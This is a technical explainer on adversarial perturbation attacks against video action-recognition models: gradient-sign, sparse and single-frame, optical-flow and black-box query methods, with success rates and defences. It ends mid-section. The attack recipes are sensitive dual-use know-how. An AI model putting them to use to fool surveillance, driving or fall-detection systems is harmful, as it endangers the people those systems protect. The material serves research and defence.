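# Small-perturbation attacks on video recognition models and why they rarely work in the physical world

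## Video classifiers, small perturbations and the attacker's access

A video recognition model is a neural network that labels a short stretch of video, usually with the name of an action such as "bowling" or "applying lipstick". *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) lists surveillance, self-driving cars and fall detection in homes for the elderly among their uses. Video models are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberately computed changes to pixel values that make the model return a wrong label while the picture looks much the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues first showed the effect in still images, and later researchers extended it to video.

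A perturbation of this kind is a set of small changes to pixel values, and it works only if those changes reach the model's input nearly intact. In most published experiments, researchers ensure this by editing a stored video file. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of a camera has a much harder task, because the lens, sensor and compression all alter small differences before they reach the model.

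### How a video becomes a clip

A digital video is a sequence of frames, commonly 25 or 30 per second. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. One step on that scale is called a grey level. Software selects a fixed number of frames from the video, resizes and crops them, and passes them to the model as a clip, which is an array with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour.

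Classifiers that sample frames from a video usually skip most of them. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that samples from a run of 64 consecutive frames, a little over two seconds at 30 frames per second. One branch receives every sixteenth frame (four frames), and the other receives every second frame (32 frames). The model never receives the other half of the run, so anything an attacker adds to those frames doesn't affect how it classifies that clip.

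Resizing comes next. For the model C3D, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, shrink each frame to 128 × 171 pixels and crop a 112 × 112 square from it. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, scale the shorter side to 256 pixels and crop a 224 × 224 square. Shrinking a frame blends neighbouring pixels, so an attacker who edits the original file has to allow for this blending. Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by adding the perturbation after resizing, as Li and colleagues do with perturbations exactly the size of C3D's input clip.

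Most systems label a whole video by running the model several times and averaging the scores. Feichtenhofer and colleagues use ten clips spread over the video and three crops of each, so the model runs thirty times. A perturbation that changes the label of one clip may therefore not change the video's label.

Because a live feed has no complete video to average over, systems usually classify it in a sliding window, as Li and colleagues describe. The system classifies the latest frames (16, for example), moves forward by a fixed number of frames, called the stride, and classifies again. This gives each action a score that changes over time. The system then smooths these scores and uses them to identify the current action. At 25 frames per second, a 16-frame window lasts 0.64 seconds. To hide an action, the attacker has to keep its score low in window after window, generally without knowing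 at which frame each window begins.

### The models and the datasets

The earliest model commonly used in attack studies combines a convolutional neural network (CNN) with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). The CNN processes each frame separately by passing small grids of learned weights, called filters, over it. The LSTM then combines the results in order, carrying information forward from step to step. The version that Carreira and Zisserman tested keeps one frame in five.

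C3D, the model of Tran and colleagues, takes clips of 16 frames. Its three-dimensional filters each span three frames and a 3 × 3 block of pixels, so the network responds to motion from its first layer on. I3D, which Carreira and Zisserman introduced, starts from a network already trained on photographs and "inflates" its flat filters by extending them through time. They trained it on 64-frame clips and tested it on whole videos of about 250 frames, and other researchers have run it at other lengths, including 90 frames. SlowFast uses the slow branch described above for what is in the scene and the fast branch for how it moves.

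Most newer models are transformers, which divide the clip into small blocks and compute how each block relates to the others. In *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022), each block covers two frames and 16 × 16 pixels. The model first learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden blocks, which make up 90 to 95 per cent of the total, and is then trained on labelled actions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also learns by filling in hidden parts, but it predicts an internal representation of them instead of their pixels. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then froze its weights and trained a small classifier on its output. The model takes clips of 16 to 64 frames at 256 × 256 or 384 × 384 pixels.

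A video encoder of this sort can also feed a large language model, which answers questions about the video. Assran and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked several other such combinations, including VideoLLaVA and two commercial systems, Gemini-2.0-flash and GPT5-mini. C3D, I3D and SlowFast date from 2014 to 2018 and differ so much from these later designs that attack results on them don't measure the vulnerability of VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 or a language model that takes video.

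Three datasets supply most of the test videos. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 kinds of action, about six seconds long on average (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition*). Kinetics-400 has ten-second videos of 400 kinds of action, about 240,000 for training and 20,000 for validation. Something-Something V2 has 220,847 videos, two to six seconds long, of people doing simple things with everyday objects, sorted into 174 classes.

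Recognising actions in Something-Something V2 depends more on motion than it does in UCF-101 or Kinetics. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can identify "riding a bike" in UCF-101 or Kinetics by recognising a bike, whereas the first frame alone cannot distinguish dropping something from picking it up. Some labels also distinguish real actions from pretended ones; *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) groups together pairs such as throwing something and pretending to throw it. Assran and colleagues report that DINOv2, an encoder trained only on still images, reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on Kinetics-400, compared with 87.3 per cent for the best V-JEPA 2. On Something-Something V2, the figures were 50.7 and 77.3 per cent. An attack that succeeds on Kinetics or UCF-101 may therefore have disrupted little more than the recognition of objects and scenery, without affecting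 how the model handles motion.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

Here $x$ is the clip, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the perturbation, an array of the same shape as $x$. The model receives $x + \delta$, with every value kept between 0 and 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any label other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a particular wrong label that the attacker chose, which is harder, especially when there are 400 labels. Li and colleagues use "target class" differently, to mean the kind of action that the attacker wants the system to miss, and any wrong label for that action counts as a success.

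The attacker must also keep $\delta$ small. A norm turns the whole array into a single number for its size, and the budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest value of the norm that the rules of the experiment allow. Three norms are common in work on video:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. A budget of 10 grey levels means that no value moves by more than 10, but all of them may move.
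- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It limits the total and lets a few values change a great deal.
- The L2,1 norm takes the L2 norm of each frame separately and adds these up, $\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2$, where $\delta_t$ is the part of the perturbation that falls on frame $t$. Keeping it low favours perturbations that touch only a few frames.

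A C3D clip, for example, has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values, and the attacker may adjust every one. Under an L-infinity limit of 10 grey levels, a pixel with red 120, green 85 and blue 200 can have red anywhere from 110 to 130, green from 75 to 95 and blue from 190 to 210. That is about 4 per cent of the full range in either direction, and papers often write the limit as 10/255. If the attacker changes every value by the full 10 levels, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 10 × √602,112, or about 7,760 grey levels.

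The number 7,760 means little without the size of the clip. The table gives the corresponding figures for larger inputs.

| Model and clip | Adjustable values | L2 norm when every value moves by 10 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| C3D, 16 frames of 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 7,760 |
| V-JEPA 2, 16 frames of 256 × 256 | 3,145,728 | 17,736 |
| I3D, 90 frames of 224 × 224 | 13,547,520 | 36,807 |
| V-JEPA 2, 64 frames of 384 × 384 | 28,311,552 | 53,209 |

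The change to each pixel is the same in every row, but the L2 norm varies almost sevenfold. Two L2 budgets are comparable only if the clips have the same shape and both papers use the same pixel scale, since some authors divide pixel values by 255 before computing the norm.

Very different perturbations can also have the same L2 norm. On a C3D clip, an attacker could reach an L2 norm of 7,760 grey levels by shifting every value by 10, by turning 308 of the 200,704 pixels from black to white, or by shifting every value in a single frame by 40. The L2,1 norm does depend on how the change is distributed across frames. It is about 31,000 when the change is spread evenly over all sixteen frames and 7,760 when it is confined to one.

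None of the three norms measures how visible a perturbation is. Fine noise with an amplitude of ten grey levels has the same L-infinity norm as brightening every other frame by ten grey levels, but a viewer is more likely to notice the brightening, which appears as a flicker.

The usual score for an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified videos that it makes the model misclassify; some papers call this the fooling ratio. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 test videos correctly and the attack turns 600 of those 800 into errors, the success rate is 75 per cent. The 200 videos that the model already got wrong do not count, because including them would make attacks on a poor model look stronger. For language models that take video as input, Lu and colleagues similarly report the percentage of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. Success rates should be reported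 with the attack's budget, which in their study was 8 grey levels in the main experiments and 16 against the two commercial systems.

### The gradient-sign method

Choosing 602,112 values by trial and error would be impractical, so the standard method uses the loss and gradient that were used to train the network. The loss is a number that is low when the model favours the correct label and high when it does not. The gradient gives, for each input or weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

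Under an L-infinity budget the best single step is simple. Where the gradient is positive, add the full allowance; where it is negative, subtract it:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Only the sign of each gradient value matters, because every pixel value may change by the same amount and any change in the right direction helps the attack.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up over many values. Suppose that raising or lowering any one value by one grey level changes the loss by a millionth. Changing all 602,112 values of a C3D clip by ten grey levels, each in the harmful direction, then raises the loss by about 6. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so this increase cuts that probability from nearly 100 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. If the directions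 are chosen at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the loss typically moves by less than 0.01. The perturbation therefore works almost entirely because its signs match those of the model's gradient, rather than because of its size. Anything that scrambles the signs before the clip reaches the model, such as a camera, can remove most of the effect without changing the amount of noise.

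This calculation treats the loss as a straight line, which it is only over short distances. The iterated form of the method takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Lu and colleagues, who credit it to Kurakin and colleagues, use it as the starting point for their own attack. With step size $\alpha$, it reads:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_\epsilon\Big(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

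The clip operation resets any value that exceeds the budget to the limit. For one group of tasks, Lu and colleagues took four steps of 2 grey levels, just enough to reach their budget of 8. For the others, they took twenty steps of 1, so that a value could reach the limit and then move back as the gradient changed. They also replaced the correct label in the loss with the model's own output on the unaltered video, so they could run the attack without knowing any labels. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that label.

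### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a model's parameters to compute its gradient. In the white-box setting, the attacker has them. Li and colleagues assume this setting, and their attacker knows the network and has its training data. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither but can still attack in two ways. One is to send the model many slightly different videos and infer from its outputs which changes help. The other, called transfer, is to compute the perturbation on a model the attacker can access (the surrogate) and use it against the hidden model (the victim). Transfer works to the extent that the two models have similar gradients, and by the sign argument above, a partial match produces only part of the effect.

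Publicly released encoders have blurred the division between white-box and black-box attacks. A company may download VideoMAE, add its own classifier and keep the finished system secret, but an attacker can download the same encoder. Lu and colleagues study this case. Their attacker knows nothing of the victim's task, training data or outputs, but has the public encoder the victim was built on. This is formally a black-box attack, although the attacker has white-box access to a large part of the system. A success rate measured this way may therefore not hold for a victim whose developers trained their own encoder from scratch.

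### Where the perturbation enters

An attacker who knows the model still has to get the perturbation into its input, and can do so in three places.

The first kind of access is to the stored file, which the attacker must be able to edit before the system processes it. The plausible case is a platform that screens uploads automatically, because the attacker is then the uploader. This attacker can set every pixel of every frame, knows the content in advance and can spend hours computing a perturbation for that one video. The attacker mainly can't control how the platform compresses and resizes the video and which frames it chooses.

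The second is the feed between camera and model. Li and colleagues suppose an attacker who intercepts the stream on the network or has already installed malware that alters it before classification. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, includes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. A fall detector in a care home with networked cameras would be a plausible target. The attacker still sets exact pixel values but does not know what the camera will record next, and so needs a universal perturbation, computed in advance to work on unseen videos. Breaking into the feed takes most of the effort, and an attacker who manages it could also cut the stream or replace it with old footage. A perturbation is better only if a person is watching the same feed and would notice the substitution.

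The third is access to the scene alone, where the attacker never touches the data and controls only objects, surfaces and light in front of the lens. Someone could try this against a passing car or a surveillance camera in a public place. It needs no break-in, which is why it worries people who deploy cameras. However, the attacker loses the pixel-level control that small-perturbation attacks rely on. They cannot add 3 grey levels to one pixel and take 5 from its neighbour, or alter the parts of the picture that show the sky or the far side of the street. The physical attacks in *Safety in Embodied AI* therefore use stickers, printed clothing and projected textures, which put conspicuous patterns on particular surfaces rather than making a faint change to the whole frame.

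Most published attacks on video models assume access to the stored file, though nobody appears to have made an exact count. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that early work on adversarial attacks in general was also digital, and assumed an ability to modify the model's input that is hard to obtain in the real world. Lu and colleagues (2025) also added their perturbations to videos from standard test collections. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) takes the third route against recent video models, using physical textures that were printed and then filmed again under controlled conditions. These attacks were not tested on any deployed system.

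## Computing a perturbation when the model is known

An attacker who has the model's parameters can treat the perturbation as the answer to an optimisation problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, state the problem as finding the $\delta$ that raises the loss as far as possible while its norm stays within the budget. Many attacks also restrict which frames may change. A mask $M$, with 1 for every pixel value in a permitted frame and 0 elsewhere, covers both cases:

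$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x + M \odot \delta,\ y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|M \odot \delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying value by value. The attacker chooses the loss, the norm and the mask, then improves $\delta$ in small steps.

### What each choice gains and costs

The usual loss, cross-entropy, can be computed from a single clip. If a system averages its scores over several clips, an attacker can target the average instead by running every clip through the model at each step. For a SlowFast system that scores thirty views of a video, this takes about thirty times as much computation as using one.

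An L-infinity limit makes each step easy to compute, but it allows the same maximum change in every frame, including frames that hardly affect the result. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change where the gradient is large, but the change may become visible there. Perturbing only a few frames reduces the total change further, but it leaves the attacker fewer values to adjust and requires knowing which frames the model will receive.

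Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attack in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took 30 steps, each a thirtieth of the perturbation budget. With steps this small, a pixel value reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and a single reversal leaves it a fifteenth of the budget short. Larger steps avoid this shortfall but follow the gradient less closely.

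Step sizes can also differ between frames. Wang and colleagues keep a running total of gradient sizes over time and take shorter steps where it is large. They also add a term to the loss that rewards a large change in the model's output relative to the change in its input. They attacked a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router passes each clip to one of several larger networks. The ordinary iterated attack on the router left an adversarially trained model with over 42 per cent accuracy, and their attack was nearly 20 per cent stronger by their measure. The comparison does not separate the effect of the step sizes from that of the extra loss term.

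### One step on a two-frame clip

A toy model shows how a video attack differs from two image attacks. Suppose that a clip has two frames of one grey pixel each, with values $a = 100$ and $b = 110$, and that the model must decide whether someone is switching a lamp on or off. It computes a score for "switching on", the correct label:

$$s = 0.05\,(a + b - 200) + 0.2\,(b - a)$$

The first part measures appearance (a lit room is bright), and the second measures change over time. Here $s = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts into a probability of 92 per cent.

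The loss rises as $s$ falls, so the attacker moves each pixel in whichever direction lowers $s$. The two derivatives are:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = 0.05 - 0.2 = -0.15 \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25$$

With a budget of 10 grey levels, one gradient-sign step raises $a$ to 110 and lowers $b$ to 100, so the room now seems to get darker.

An attacker who treated the frames as separate photographs could use only the appearance part. Its derivative is +0.05 for both frames, so the attacker would darken both.

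| Perturbation | First frame | Second frame | Score | Probability of "switching on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Two separate image attacks | 90 | 100 | 1.5 | 82% |
| One step on the whole clip | 110 | 100 | −1.5 | 18% |

Both attacks change every pixel by 10 levels, but only the attack on the whole clip changes the label. Darkening the first frame helps the model classify the clip correctly because it makes the increase in brightness larger. The temporal part of the gradient has opposite signs in the two frames, and in the first frame it outweighs the appearance part.

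Real models may depend less on change over time than this toy model does. Hwang and colleagues tested four convolutional models on Kinetics-400 clips that all four had classified correctly. They replaced every frame of each clip with a copy of a single frame, which removes all motion, and the models still classified 62 to 69 per cent of the clips correctly. The models were I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN (a deep network that saves computation by filtering its internal feature channels separately) and X3D (a smaller network derived from SlowFast).

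The same researchers then measured how much more effective a perturbation is when it varies over time. They limited every perturbation to 4 grey levels, and the table gives the accuracy that remained under attack.

| Model | All frames computed together | Each frame computed separately | Same pattern in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 1.0% | 17.9% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
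| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 11.8% | 26.6% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Repeating one pattern weakened the attack on every model, but computing each frame's perturbation separately weakened it by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. The separate perturbations were still computed from the video model's gradients, so each included a temporal part, unlike the image attacks in the toy example. Once an attacker has those gradients, optimising all frames together adds little on these models.

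### Sparse perturbations and recurrent networks

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, asked how few frames an attacker needs to change. Their targets combined a CNN with a recurrent network such as an LSTM. Instead of fixing a budget in advance, they made the size of the perturbation part of the objective. For a single video it has this form:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\|M \odot \delta\|_{2,1} - \mathcal{L}(x + M \odot \delta,\ y)$$

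The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts against the rise in loss.

Penalizing the L2,1 norm can leave whole frames unchanged. A tiny perturbation of L2 size $r$ on one frame raises the loss by at most $r$ times the length of that frame's gradient and incurs a penalty of $\lambda r$. If the gradient is shorter than $\lambda$, the penalty exceeds the increase in loss, and the frame's perturbation stays at zero. A penalty on the squared L2 norm would grow only as $r^2$, which is negligible for very small $r$, so almost every frame would change.

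The temporal mask gives stricter control because it sets the perturbation to zero in the frames the attacker excludes, so the attacker can fix the exact number of altered frames. The penalty can help choose among the remaining frames, but the attacker has to tune $\lambda$, and the L2,1 norm doesn't prevent a large change to an individual pixel.

Changing a few frames can be enough because a recurrent network carries information forward. An LSTM stores a set of numbers called the cell state, and at frame $t$ it updates them as follows:

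$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from the current frame, $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, and $f_t$ controls how much of the old state remains. A perturbation in one frame changes $g_t$ and therefore $c_t$, and the next update starts from the altered state. If $f$ stays at 0.95, about 60 per cent of the change remains after ten clean frames. If $f$ is 0.5, about a thousandth remains. The altered state also affects later values of $f$, $i$ and $g$, so the change may grow instead of fading.

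Because of this propagation, the earlier a changed frame appears, the more outputs it can affect. Wei and colleagues also used this propagation to save computation, by generating a perturbation on a shortened video and applying it to the full version. On UCF-101, their attack succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time with only one frame changed.

The sparse method's success depends partly on the type of network. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, tested it against three convolutional models on Kinetics-400. It succeeded on 81 per cent of videos with I3D, 72 per cent with SlowFast and 68 per cent with ir-CSN. They argue that it did worse than their own attack because these models have no recurrent state. However, the comparison did not hold both attacks to the same budget, so part of the difference may have another cause.

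### Passing gradients through an optical-flow estimator

Some action classifiers are two-stream models, with one network for the frames and another for optical flow, a map of how far each point moves horizontally and vertically between consecutive frames. The second network does not take the pixels directly, so to attack it, an attacker has to find pixel changes that distort the estimated motion.

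Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, did this for the motion network alone. Standard flow algorithms such as TV-L1 and Farneback provide no easy gradient, so they used FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow. Eleven frames enter FlowNet2 in consecutive pairs, and the resulting ten flow maps go to the classifier. The chain rule then gives the gradient at a frame $x_t$ in the middle of the clip:

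$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial F_{t-1}}\frac{\partial F_{t-1}}{\partial x_t} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial F_t}\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_t}$$

$F_t$ is the flow from frame $t$ to frame $t+1$. A middle frame $t$ affects both $F_{t-1}$ and $F_t$, so its gradient has two terms, which may reinforce or partly cancel each other. The gradients for the first and last frames have only one term each.

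The researchers compared three attacks that use this gradient on UCF-101. The first changes all eleven frames in a single gradient-sign step. The second ranks the frames by the average size of their gradients and changes them one at a time, stopping when the label changes. The third also changes one frame at a time but recomputes the gradients and ranking after each change. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered clips was 74.01 per cent.

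| Attack | Accuracy at $\epsilon$ = 0.005 | Frames changed | Accuracy at $\epsilon$ = 0.035 | Frames changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames in one step | 25.74% | 11 | 12.90% | 11 |
| One frame at a time, original gradient | 25.25% | 2.44 | 11.08% | 2.75 |
| One frame at a time, new gradient each time | 3.80% | 2.94 | 0.08% | 2.07 |

The frame counts are averages over successful attacks. The paper does not specify the scale of $\epsilon$. If the $\epsilon$ values are fractions of the full pixel range, they equal about 1.3 and 8.9 grey levels.

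Recomputing the gradient mattered more than the size of the perturbation budget. At the smallest budget, the attack that recomputed it reduced the model's accuracy further than the one-step attack did with seven times the budget. The one-step attack changes all eleven frames using a gradient computed on the original clip, and that gradient is out of date as soon as the first frame changes.

The successful attacks changed two or three frames on average, but over 40 per cent of those with recomputed gradients and nearly 60 per cent of those with the original gradient changed only one. In one example, the classifier labelled a clip as "rowing" with 99.79 per cent confidence. Altering two frames changed the label to "front crawl" with 49.58 per cent confidence, and altering all eleven changed it to "breaststroke" with 97.88 per cent.

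The attack also worked on whole videos, which the model labels by averaging its scores for successive eleven-frame clips. Inkawhich and colleagues altered one clip after another until the average gave a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 80.96 to 3.91 per cent at the smallest budget.

### Changing one frame of a convolutional model's clip

*Just One Moment* attacks a single frame of a 32-frame clip with the iterated gradient-sign method. Hwang and colleagues attacked each frame position in turn on 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos to find the most vulnerable one. On I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was far more vulnerable than its neighbours because of how the networks process frames over time.

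I3D's first layer combines five frames at a time and moves forward two frames between outputs. A pooling layer then keeps every second output, which leaves one for every four input frames. In the version tested, the first layer's average weights for the five frames were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame counts for more than the other four together. In the outputs that the pooling layer keeps, the fifth frames are frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31.

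The reason for the same spacing is different for SlowFast. Its fast branch receives all 32 frames, but its slow branch receives only every fourth frame, from frame 1 to frame 29, so a change to one of those frames enters both branches.

The third model, ir-CSN, skips no frames in its early layers and was vulnerable throughout the clip. With a budget of 16 grey levels, the attack succeeded on at least 75.4 per cent of videos at every position. The first and last frames were somewhat more vulnerable, probably because the network pads the ends of the clip with zeros.

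The researchers then attacked only the most vulnerable frame of each model: frame 31 for I3D, 29 for SlowFast and 1 for ir-CSN. The success rates were as follows.

| Model | 2 grey levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

An attacker can find the most vulnerable frame without computing gradients. Adding random noise of up to 64 grey levels to one frame at a time identified the same frames, and 100 clips were enough for the search. Computing an effective perturbation for that frame still requires the model's parameters.

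A universal perturbation needs a much larger budget. The researchers averaged the gradients over many videos, took 100 steps instead of 30, and tested the result on 1,000 other videos. Computed from 1,500 videos with a budget of 32 grey levels, the perturbation succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the test videos for all three models. For I3D and SlowFast, success rose above 90 per cent with only 500 or 1,000 videos when the researchers computed the perturbation on all the vulnerable frames at once and then added it to the most vulnerable one.

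### Dense and sparse perturbations compared

Concentrating a perturbation in one frame lowers its success rate surprisingly little. The dense attack by Hwang and colleagues succeeded on 99.7 per cent of videos with I3D, 97.7 per cent with SlowFast and 91.7 per cent with ir-CSN when changes were limited to 4 grey levels. The one-frame attack at the same limit succeeded on 95, 90 and 79 per cent. The two tests used different selections of Kinetics-400 videos, so the gaps of about 5 to 13 points are approximate.

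The success rate is lower, but the attacker changes only one frame instead of 32. If every pixel value the attacker may change moves by the full limit, the L2,1 norm falls to 1/32 of its value for the 32-frame perturbation, and the L2 norm falls to about 18 per cent. Raising the one-frame limit to 16 grey levels increases the success rate to at least 97 per cent on all three models, and the L2 norm is still about 30 per cent lower than that of the 32-frame perturbation with a limit of 4 grey levels.

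In *Just One Moment*, fifteen people compared original and perturbed versions of videos and of single frames. They often noticed the perturbation when they viewed the altered frame as a still image, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. In the moving video, where the altered frame appears for only 33 or 40 milliseconds, they reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. Someone stepping through the footage might still find the altered frame. The participants easily noticed a flickering attack, which changes the overall colour of every frame.

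Software can inspect every frame of a video. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called AdvIT that finds adversarial frames by checking their consistency over time. A single altered frame contrasts clearly with the clean frames on either side, which helps such a detector find it. *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (2020) instead argues for changes that resemble the natural fluctuations of video, which detectors that look for anomalous image patterns should miss.

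An attack that alters only one frame also depends on timing. If the software skips that frame when it samples the video, the attack has no effect. If the clip starts one frame earlier or later than expected, the altered frame lands in a different position, where I3D or SlowFast may be much less sensitive. A perturbation computed for one position also tends to be less effective at others, although on I3D and ir-CSN it transfers fairly well to adjacent frames.

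Dense perturbations also depend on their position in the clip. Hwang and colleagues replaced every frame of each attacked clip with copies of a single perturbed frame from it. I3D's accuracy rose from 0.3 to 61.1 per cent, close to the 69.1 per cent it reached on clips made the same way from clean frames. The perturbation still matched the image beneath it, but nearly every copy was in a different position from the one the attacker had computed it for.

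### White-box tests on transformer models

*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 19 models on 100 Kinetics-400 videos, including the transformers TimeSformer, Video Swin, VideoMAE and VideoMAEv2. Perturbations were limited to 8 grey levels, and iterated white-box attacks ran for 20 steps. Across all models, the iterated gradient-sign method succeeded on 93.0 per cent of correctly classified videos.

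If that average weights all 19 models equally, the attack's average success rate on the four transformers was at least about 67 per cent, which is what it would be if the attack had succeeded every time on the other 15. The central finding on convolutional models, that a small dense perturbation defeats most classifications, therefore also holds for these transformers.

The success rates for individual models are lower because they average over stronger and weaker attacks. The rate was 69.1 per cent on VideoMAE, 66.0 on VideoMAEv2, 66.1 on TimeSformer and 62.0 on Video Swin. Among convolutional models it ranged from 54.9 per cent on TSM to 76.9 on R(2+1)D. With only 100 videos, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines evidence across frames matters more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. The most resistant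 model, TAdaFormer, had an average success rate of 49.5 per cent, even though the perturbations used against it were the largest on average.

Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on the original VideoMAE-Base, a public encoder, and used them against AdaTAD, a model that finds when actions occur in a long video and contains a fine-tuned VideoMAE. AdaTAD's accuracy fell from 53.17 to 3.05 per cent. This was a harder test than a fully white-box attack because the attacker had only the public encoder, not AdaTAD's fine-tuned weights.

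The standard defence, training on perturbed videos, helps only partly. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues trained convolutional and transformer models this way on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, another collection of short action videos. The models' best average accuracy against strong video attacks was 41.05 per cent, 9.77 points above an earlier defence.

There is less evidence on sparse attacks against newer models. *VCR-Bench* does not include an attack restricted to a few frames, and its 19 models do not include V-JEPA 2. The four-frame pattern in I3D and SlowFast came from skipped frames and unequal weights in particular layers, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern in a transformer. VideoMAE compares every block of the clip with every other. This might make it vulnerable at all positions, as ir-CSN was, or spread the influence of one frame too thinly to change the label.

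Results on frame order also conflict. Hwang and colleagues proposed shuffling nearby frames as a defence, which raised I3D's accuracy under the dense attack from 0.3 to 94.1 per cent. In the 2026 benchmark, shuffling reduced the success rate of the iterated gradient-sign method only from 93.0 to 92.8 per cent. The benchmark used twice the budget and, where possible, let the attacker compute gradients through the defence. But Hwang and colleagues also tested an attack designed with knowledge of the shuffling, and I3D still classified 97.6 per cent of those videos correctly.

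## Attacking a model whose workings are hidden

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters must either query the model or rely on transfer, depending on what the system returns. Querying requires a system that accepts the attacker's videos, usually thousands of times, and returns a result each time. A platform that screens uploads or a paid recognition service might do this. Some systems return a label with its probability, but *Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial ones typically return only the label. A camera in someone else's building returns nothing to an outsider, so the attacker must rely on transfer. Transfer requires no contact with the victim model, but the attacker then can't check the perturbation before using it.

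### What a gradient costs in queries

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from outputs is to raise one pixel value slightly, send the clip and record how the score changes. A C3D clip has 602,112 values, so a single gradient takes that many queries, and a 30-step attack takes about 18 million. At ten queries a second, this would take three weeks. A 64-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels has 9.6 million values, so each gradient needs sixteen times as many queries.

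Changing all the values at once is cheaper. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that earlier researchers had used against image models, adds random noise to the whole input many times and averages the noise, weighted by the loss it produced:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(x+\sigma u_k)\,u_k$$

Each $u_k$ is a random array of the same shape as the clip, $\sigma$ sets the noise strength, and $n$ is the number of queries. Noise that raises the loss gets more weight, so the average tends to point towards the true gradient. The attacker usually tries both each noise array and its negative, $-u_k$, which cancels the part of the loss common to both.

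The estimated gradient is only slightly aligned with the true gradient. A common measure of alignment is the cosine between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With $m$ random directions and $d$ values to estimate, the cosine is roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$ when $m$ is much smaller than $d$. For 48 directions and a 32-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 0.003. Such a poor estimate can still work because small gains accumulate over many steps, but each step requires more queries. The attacker can improve the estimate by reducing $d$.

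### Starting from image models

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) reduced $d$ from millions to a few thousand. They describe their attack, V-BAD, as the first black-box attack on video models. It assumes that the attacker sees only the top label and its probability.

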